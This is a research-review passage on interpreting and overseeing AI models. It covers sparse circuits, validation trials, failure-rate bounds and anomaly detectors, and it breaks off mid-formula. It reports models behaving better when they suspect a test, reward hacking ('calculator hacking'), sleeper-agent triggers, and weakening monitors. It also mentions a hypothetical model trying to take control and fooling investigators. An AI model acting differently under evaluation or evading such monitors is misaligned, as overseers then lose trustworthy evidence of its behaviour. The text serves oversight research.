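Researchers can also simplify a language model's internal connections without choosing its concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

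For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit with only nine connections determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second neuron.

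Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute this average, and they correctly predicted that the full model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction of an error in a new situation is strong evidence for the explanation.

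The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need much more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

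Small circuits can also be unfaithful. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication on simple English sentences, which found smaller circuits in most of the comparisons. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had never learned this rule.

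In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, and it often found circuits that almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81 percent of those cases, so the circuits did not describe how the model worked. The replication replaced the parts it removed with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the problem worse. Its results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training.

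Even in a sparse model, most individual weights lack a short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Weights with large effects were more likely to have a reliable rule, but only about a quarter of those in the sparse models had one.

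### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Two projects from 2026 reduced the penalty by limiting how many features are active at once, while leaving most weights nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active on any token. Using short descriptions of these neurons, a language model predicted with 87 percent accuracy when they would be active. Its accuracy was 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same text-prediction error, and guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers then searched for circuits behind 15 predictions and found them for 14, using at most 50 neurons each, with a median of 12. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons as the sparse one to predict text equally well.

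In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At each layer, the model rewrites its activations as a combination of a few entries from a large fixed dictionary, as a sparse autoencoder would, and later computation can use only the information in those entries. Training took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability, which is far less than weight sparsity requires. However, the connections between features remain dense, so the method doesn't by itself produce small circuits.

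### Networks that report their own sufficient subset

Finding the smallest sufficient subset of a finished network is usually impractical. Bassan and colleagues, who proved some of the results behind this, instead train a network to produce a small subset along with its answer. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features above a threshold form the subset. The network then runs again with only those features held fixed. Training minimizes

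prediction error + λ × (error in reproducing the first answer) + ξ × (sum of the scores)

The second term encourages the subset to be sufficient, and the third keeps it small. During training, features outside the subset can take fixed neutral values, random values, or values chosen adversarially to try to change the answer. The researchers report small, faithful subsets on image and text classification, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks.

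Training makes insufficient subsets less common but does not rule them out. A subset can also pass the test without showing the real reason for a decision. The network processes the whole scan before choosing a subset, so it could keep a blank patch in the top left corner for disease and one in the bottom right for health. If everything else were replaced with gray, it could recover its answer from the patch's position. Random replacements would make this harder, because the kept patch would be harder to distinguish from the rest of the image.

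### Additive models with a few interactions

Neural additive models allow stronger guarantees. The simplest kind gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

People can draw each feature's effect as a curve. A program can find the smallest sufficient subset of features with a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the model's size, although each check can be hard. More general models add terms for pairs, triples or larger groups of features, and the size of the largest group is called the order. Even small groups can make the search as hard as it is for ordinary networks, but Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around this difficulty.

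Their first method uses a stricter test. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, one using features 1 and 2 and the other using features 2 and 3. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the terms are −2 and 3 when feature 2 is off, and 3 and −2 when it is on. The total is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. The strict test allows feature 2 to be off in one term and on in the other, which gives −4, so it rejects this subset. Any subset that passes is sufficient, and the program can analyze each term separately, but the smallest subset that passes may contain more features than necessary.

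The second method merges overlapping groups until each feature belongs to at most one. If the merged groups are small, the program can find the true smallest subset. Refaeli and colleagues tested this on bike-rental data with 12 features and a limit of about an hour per case.

| Order | Accuracy | Average subset size | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6% | 2.8 features | 4 minutes |
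| 3 | 91.8% | 2.9 features | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 93.0% | 3.4 features | 58 minutes |

At order 4, the program produced a usable explanation for only 32 percent of cases, and the averages in that row cover only those cases. An additive model without interactions took under two seconds per case. Interactions take longer partly because the program has to consider every combination of features that might vary within a merged group, which means 16 combinations for a group of four and 64 for a group of six.

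These guarantees cover only small changes to the input. For a heart disease model with 13 features, the strict method needed an average of 3.8 features to protect the result against small changes. When the other features could take any value in the range of the training data, it needed about eight.

### What a simpler model reveals about the original

If a simpler model performs as well as the original, the task didn't require the extra complexity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to remove many of a trained language model's attention connections while keeping its original prediction error, so the model didn't need all of them. The smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found at equal error support the same conclusion for simple coding tasks.

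If the simpler model is less accurate, the gap is an estimate of how much the short account leaves out. On California house prices, the additive model of Refaeli and colleagues was right 86.2 percent of the time, and a model with all pairs of features was right 88.9 percent of the time. With more than 4,000 test cases, that gap is too large to be chance, so a list of separate effects would miss something useful. On heart disease, both models were right for 52 of 61 patients. This suggests that interactions between features don't matter much there, but the test is so small that one patient changes the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

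A gap in accuracy can also come from poor training or badly chosen concepts, so it doesn't prove that every simpler model would fail. A small average gap doesn't show who the extra errors affect. A simpler diagnostic model might lose only one percentage point of accuracy overall because it misses every case of a rare disease.

A model with a simple form can still use concepts that people don't understand. "Flag the scan if s is positive" is a short rule, but s combines ten thousand pixels into a number that people have no name for. In the model by Mack and colleagues, positive and negative values of the same dictionary entry usually stand for unrelated concepts, and the researchers had to separate the two before trying to interpret them. The three rules for predicting arrests, by contrast, use age, sex and prior offenses, which people already understand. A defendant can see that the first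 rule applies to every man aged 18 to 20, and can argue that this is unfair.

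## Judging a system by how it behaves

When no readable model is accurate enough, an overseer can still measure how often a complicated one is right. Medicine has long judged drugs by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. Some philosophers argue that a good enough track record can replace explanations for AI systems too. Critics reply that the usual records measure only the software's performance, not the decisions people make with it.

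### Reliability in place of reasons

London (2019) argued that when doctors don't understand the causes of a disease, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms the patients whose disease the explainable system misses. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argued more generally that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them, even if nobody can explain any of them. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, added that a model can be useful even if it is wrong about how the world works. For example, astronomers predicted the planets' movements accurately for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the center.

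Durán and Jongsma require more than a high test score for a system to count as reliable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, illustrates their standard with a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a test but still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Expert knowledge is a weaker safeguard for diffuse decisions, since no expert can judge ten thousand unnamed cues.

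Buijsman argues that many current systems need explanations even if only outcomes matter, because people can make inaccurate decisions even with an accurate system. In one study he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a program that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 53.9 percent of the time with the program and 55.5 percent without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the program's was different. People can also rely on a system too much. When 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, those whose assistant was 85 percent accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose assistant was 75 percent accurate.

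Buijsman's other argument is that mistakes are harder to contest and correct without explanations. There is little evidence that explanations would solve these problems. In most of the studies he cites, people who saw attribution scores, or examples of what would have changed the output, made decisions that were little or no better than those of people who didn't. He blames the explanations, since the people who saw them were no better at predicting the system's outputs either. In a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easy to check did reduce overreliance. But if a decision has no short, faithful explanation, the better explanation Buijsman hopes for may not exist.

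He therefore recommends giving opaque systems jobs in which nobody has to explain their output. One health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score high and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who decided it. The software could still send one group's claims to the slower human review more often, but comparing referral rates would reveal this.

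Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. Much of the dispute then depends on whether anyone has measured those results.

### Models that get the same score for different reasons

The easiest evidence to get comes from a held-out test, in which developers set aside part of their data before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. High accuracy shows that the model hasn't just memorized its training cases. But in medical imaging, the held-out scans come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training scans, so a shortcut the model learned in training usually works on the held-out scans too.

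A held-out test also can't distinguish between models that reach the same score in different ways. Suppose a model adds up two cues, a sign of disease a and a scanner setting b, each of which is +1 or −1:

s = w₁a + w₂b

The model reports disease if s is positive. At the training hospital, each cue matches the true diagnosis 90 percent of the time. Because a and b are equal in every training scan, ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. One training run might end with weights of 0.8 and 0.3, and another with 0.3 and 0.8.

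The two models' scores match on every scan from this hospital, so both are right 90 percent of the time. At another hospital that chose the scanner setting at random, the first model would still be right 90 percent of the time because it relies on the sign of disease, while the second would be right only half the time because it relies on the scanner setting.

This problem is called underspecification because the data and the test score don't determine the model that training produces. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found it in networks that detect eye disease. Networks that differed only in their random seed did about equally well on the usual test, but their results varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Diffuse models can differ from each other in this way more than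 models with two cues can, because training can spread weight across thousands of correlated cues in many ways.

### Other hospitals and smaller groups

External validation tests the model on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. It would expose the model that relies on the scanner setting, but would miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as the chest tube.

Separate results for each subgroup can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, such as detecting a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, and the model detects 76 of them. It detects only 10 of the 20 without a tube. The overall detection rate is 86 percent, but the rate for untreated patients is 50 percent. An auditor can find this gap without knowing how the model works, but only if they think to compare patients with and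 without a tube.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, describe a more extreme case, in which a model that detected hip fractures did no better than chance once researchers controlled for factors such as the type of scanner. In their own study, they grouped patients in MIMIC-CXR by medical history and trained classifiers to estimate each patient's risk of 13 findings from the summaries of earlier hospital stays. For a collapsed lung, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.712 from these summaries alone, compared with 0.879 for a DenseNet-121 that used the X-rays.

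To test whether the image model could do more than separate high-risk from low-risk patients, the researchers matched each patient who had a finding with a patient who had nearly the same estimated risk but no such finding. In the matched group, the AUC for a collapsed lung fell to 0.722, and the AUCs for the other 12 findings also fell significantly.

The drop could mean that the model partly recognizes patients with a history of illness instead of the disease itself. But matching also removes many easy cases, because healthy patients with a high estimated risk may have X-rays that look abnormal. In a second test, the researchers kept all the patients and weighted each one so that history no longer predicted the finding:

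weight = P(y) / P(y | history)

Here y is whether the patient has the finding. If 10 percent of all patients have it, a patient who has it gets a weight of 5 if their estimated risk was 2 percent, and 0.2 if it was 50 percent. The AUCs fell again, but by less, and the change was significant for only six findings. This suggests that difficult cases explain much of the drop in the matched group.

Performance also varied with patients' estimated risk. For fluid in the lungs, the AUC was 0.90 among the quarter of patients at lowest risk and 0.81 among the quarter at highest risk. A hospital that used the model mainly for patients doctors already suspected of having the condition would find it less useful than the overall score implies.

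### Changing one factor

Differences between groups don't show what caused them, because the groups usually differ in many ways. An auditor can get closer to the cause by changing one factor in the input and running the model again. Suppose a lender's application form records the applicant's sex, and the lender's model adds up points for 2,000 features. The score is then

score = g(all other features) + h(sex)

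If the auditor changes only the recorded sex, g stays the same and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Any difference shows that the model uses the applicant's sex, and the auditor doesn't need to know what the other 1,999 features contributed. Researchers used the same method when they planted cues in questions given to language models.

The comparison still works if sex interacts with other features, but the effect of changing the recorded sex can then differ between applicants. If the change adds 10 points for half of them and subtracts 10 for the rest, the average effect is zero even though the model uses sex in every decision. The auditor should therefore look at the effect on each applicant as well as the average.

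Changing one factor to see whether the decision changes doesn't work when nobody can change that factor alone. If a lender's form doesn't record race, the model may still infer it from address, employment history and hundreds of other features. Changing the address tests only whether the model uses the address. To test for race, the auditor would have to decide how all the other features would differ if the same applicant were of another race, and people disagree about what that would mean.

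The race and insurance signals in X-rays are even harder to change, because they are spread over the whole image. An image generator could produce a version of a scan that a classifier assigns to another race, but it might also alter bone density, body build or signs of disease. If the diagnosis changed, the auditor couldn't tell which alteration was responsible. For such factors, auditors can only compare error rates between groups.

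### A randomized trial of breast screening

A randomized trial measures the results of people and software working together, so its results reflect any tendency people have to ignore the software or trust it too much. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

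Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, according to Lund University, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

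The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good test of a screening method because interval cancers are the ones that the method missed. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
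|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but chance could easily explain this difference. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse, meaning that its rate was no more than 20 percent higher. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial narrowly met its target.

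The statistically significant difference in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29 percent increase reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early was valuable, but others might never have caused harm, and these results don't show how many.

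The clearest benefit was to the radiologists' workload. AuntMinnie reports that they did 44 percent less screen reading, with no increase in false positives. A health service could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence, even if nobody can explain its risk scores.

The result applies to the system the trial tested, version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Because of underspecification, a retrained version could match the old one on a held-out test and still behave differently in a clinic. Repeating a trial of this size for every update would be impractical, so hospitals also have to track outcomes after each update.

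### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a large trial can miss a rare failure. If the AI system caused a serious error for one woman in 100,000, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the 53,043 women in the AI group experienced one.

The same arithmetic limits what any clean test record can prove. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is

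p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95 percent upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone don't show that.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in ten million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Tests that resemble one another provide less evidence than the table implies. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded 30 ways, and the wording rarely affects the result, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the bound is close to 3 percent.

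The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose the system always fails on a kind of case that makes up 1 percent of real use but never appears in the tests. It could pass every test and still make 100,000 errors in ten million decisions, ten times the bound implied by 3,000 tests without an error. With a diffuse model, the overseer may not know what kind of case to look for. Some researchers hope to estimate rare failure rates from a network's weights instead of from samples.

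Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with de-identified ChatGPT conversations, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

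The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate for most behaviors whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the scoring used in training. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

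The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had seen before, aiming to catch any that occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of traffic. A behavior just below that threshold would still occur almost 300 times in ten million replies.

### Models that recognize tests

An X-ray classifier processes a test scan like any other scan, but a language model may detect that a request looks like a test and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it correctly identifies 90 percent of tests. Only 300 of 3,000 clean results would then be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in real use would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

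*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown 746 transcripts and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than that developer's older ones. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models. These figures measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

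Adding or removing a sign that a task is a test can show whether models act on the belief that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. An overseer who saw only the runs with the sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The sentence might also have worked as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model had already guessed that it was being tested.

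Developers have started to report that awareness of being tested affects their models' choices, but they say little about how much it changes behavior. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed internal signs that this awareness had influenced a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

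More realistic tests should help. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional tests. Developers can compare any test with real conversations in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in one set of tests, which covered attempts to bypass Beam's safeguards. The report warns, however, that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

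If tests before release are unreliable, developers have to depend more on monitoring models in use. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

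## Explanations that machines use and people do not read

Most monitors check what a model writes and does. A program can also examine the calculation inside the model, including parts that no person could follow. A faithful explanation supports predictions, which a program can make as well as a person can. An explanation with millions of parts would be useless in a letter to a loan applicant, but a program might still use it to estimate how often a model fails or to flag a single decision. Mathematicians already do something similar when a computer checks a proof that is too long to read, and they read only the theorem and the verdict.

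### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems doing what people intend. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) A guard wants a diamond to stay in the vault, but the model predicts the same pictures whether the diamond stays put or a thief replaces it with a fake.

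ARC's proposal starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond looks safe only because it is safe. A program searches for an explanation, called the "normal reason", of how the model's weights produce the pictures in those cases. For each new prediction that the diamond will look safe, the program checks whether the normal reason still accounts for it. Suppose the normal reason is that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement changes even though the picture stays the same, so the normal reason no longer applies.

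Suppose the model's score for "the diamond will be visible" is the sum of two internal contributions. The first is 5 if the model predicts the diamond will stay put, and 0 otherwise. The second is 5 if the model predicts someone will feed the cameras a false picture, and 0 otherwise. In the trusted set, the diamond stays put 80 percent of the time and nobody tampers with the cameras.

| | Diamond stays put | False picture | Score |
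|---|---|---|---|
| Average trusted case | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Trusted case with a safe diamond | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New case | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The new case has the same score as a safe one. But compared with the trusted average, the usual contribution is 4 points lower, and a contribution that never varied before is 5 points higher. A program can raise an alarm based on these differences even if nobody knows what the contributions stand for, and it can easily compare ten thousand of them.

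ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an unusual input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a language model's story gets a fact wrong. The model may not know the fact, or it may be predicting that the character wouldn't.

### Estimating an average without running the network

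A real network doesn't come with a list of labeled contributions, so researchers need a definition of "explanation" that a program can work with. ARC tests explanations by their predictions. If a program has explained a behavior, it should be able to calculate from the weights how often that behavior occurs, which is called a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Similarly, to find the average total of a hundred dice, someone can roll them many times or calculate that it is 350.

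*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents mechanistic estimates for simple networks with random weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a ReLU. The network's inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. The estimation program keeps a summary of how the activations vary and updates it layer by layer, instead of running inputs through the network.

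The summary consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations. Second-order cumulants are their variances and their covariances, which measure how much two activations vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, such as a lean to one side, and are all zero for a bell curve. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples, so nobody would read a summary that includes third-order cumulants.

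### One layer by hand

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Two neurons compute

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, z₂ = x₁

and then apply a ReLU. Before the ReLU, both averages are 0. The variance of z₁ is 0.6² + 0.8², which is 1, and the variance of z₂ is also 1. Because both neurons use x₁, their covariance is 0.6.

The ReLU sets half of each neuron's values to zero. The average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The average square falls from 1 to 0.5, so the new variance is 0.5 − 0.40², or 0.34. To update the covariance, the program multiplies it by each neuron's chance of being above zero, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

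| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each neuron | 0 | 0.40 |
| Variance of each neuron | 1 | 0.34 |
| Covariance | 0.6 | 0.15 (exact value 0.18) |

The rule for the covariance is an approximation, and it is noticeably wrong here. But in a random network of width n, the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/√n. For a width of 256, that is 0.06, and the approximation's error is only about 2 percent.

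The next layer introduces another error. Suppose a neuron there adds the two outputs. The sum has an average of 0.80 and, by the program's figures, a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.15, or 0.98. Neither output is ever negative, so the sum can't be negative either, and applying another ReLU leaves its average at 0.80. The program calculates 0.92 instead, because it treats the sum as a bell curve, which puts 21 percent of the values below zero. Tracking third-order cumulants would help, since they measure how much the sum's distribution leans to one side. A wider layer would also help, because a sum of hundreds of small contributions is usually close to a bell curve.

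### How the estimates compare with sampling

Wu and colleagues showed that if the program tracks cumulants up to order K, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. For a fixed depth and a wide enough network, their most efficient version needs roughly 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proofs assume that each neuron applies a polynomial instead of a ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks followed the same pattern.

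The experiments checked each estimate against an average over about 17 billion samples. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the best versions. With four hidden layers, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much, and in some cases more than 100. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

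The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers changed the last hidden layer to output whether a value exceeded 3, and compared their method with drawing about 5,700 samples, which took a similar amount of computation. When an event's probability is well below 1 in 5,700, the samples usually contain none, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. For events with a probability of about two in a million, the mechanistic estimates had a typical error of less than 30 percent. Testers would need more than a million clean runs to rule out an event that rare. The estimates remained better than the alternatives until the probability was close to two in a hundred million.

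These results count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the current software loses some of its advantage, which Wu and colleagues think better engineering could fix. Other limits are more fundamental:

- The weights are random. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random as training proceeds.
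- The inputs follow a known formula. Nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot.
- The error grows with depth, which doesn't happen with sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, so with K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply it by eight.

ARC is working on depth and training separately. In 2026 it ran a public contest on estimating the outputs of random networks, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announces a round with networks four times as deep as before. ARC explains in its own announcement that it starts with random networks because good methods for trained ones are hard to design, even when the networks are tiny. It offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for explaining a model completely.

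### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, describes its plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, meaning that an analysis of how it works can predict the result about as well as running it. Mathematicians and physicists have long found such explanations for results that surprised them. For example, about one in 230 numbers close to 1 followed by a hundred zeros is prime, and mathematicians can calculate this without testing any. Anyone can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves simple math problems, but nobody can derive the rate from its weights. Christiano thinks the two cases differ only in complexity, and that the bet is very likely to succeed.

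The riskier bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than producing the behavior. Mathematicians have explained by hand many phenomena that they discovered by hand. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, produces the network's behavior, so Christiano hopes that it can find the explanations too. He gives this bet less than even odds. The history of mathematics supports it only weakly, because mathematicians chose which problems to study and are more likely to remember the ones they solved.

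Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and he says explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

In replies to readers, Christiano describes what people could learn from an explanation they can't read. With an explanation of a chess program, a user could ask how likely the program is to win from a given position, and the answer would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying to win. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess or contain a statement such as "the program is trying to lose". An overseer could likewise ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find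 something terrible, and the estimate should rise sharply if a model started trying to take control. Christiano acknowledges that this would fail if the model could also fool the investigators.

Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025, is much more pessimistic in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. ARC often studies an easier problem in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer, and a program must quickly detect when a faster model's answer would differ. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. A chess program can be trusted if it checks every possible continuation, but a neural network that usually picks the same moves may have no parts that correspond to that search. If the models use web search, an explanation of why they agree must include facts about what is on the web.

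An explanation of a language model has to assume some facts about the world, since no analysis of the weights could derive which city is the capital of France. But if it also assumes that the model behaves well when asked to, it can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending to. Christiano says that ARC has yet to reach several of its goals, including separating what a model has learned about the world from how it calculates.

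### Linear probes as alarms

Developers can build simpler alarms without a full explanation. The simplest is a linear probe. One way to make one is to average a layer's activations over harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. The result is a direction w. For each new request with activations h, a program computes

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small public language model from Meta, a layer has 4,096 activations per token, so the check takes 4,096 multiplications. The model itself performs about eight billion for each token.

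Nobody has to put the direction into words, because developers can measure how often the alarm is right. Smith and colleagues did this for their probe for harmful intent, which was nearly perfect.

A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, and may miss anything that differs from them. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a similar probe on models that sometimes follow a faulty rule. The probe, trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, had an average AUC of only 0.64 and did no better than guessing on arithmetic.

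### Detecting unusual activations

An anomaly detector needs examples of normal behavior only. A common version works as follows:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations in one or more layers.
3. Calculate the average μ of the activations and their covariances Σ.
4. For a new input with activations h, calculate the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how far h is from the average relative to the usual variation.
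5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 5 percent of trusted inputs exceed.

The formula for the distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

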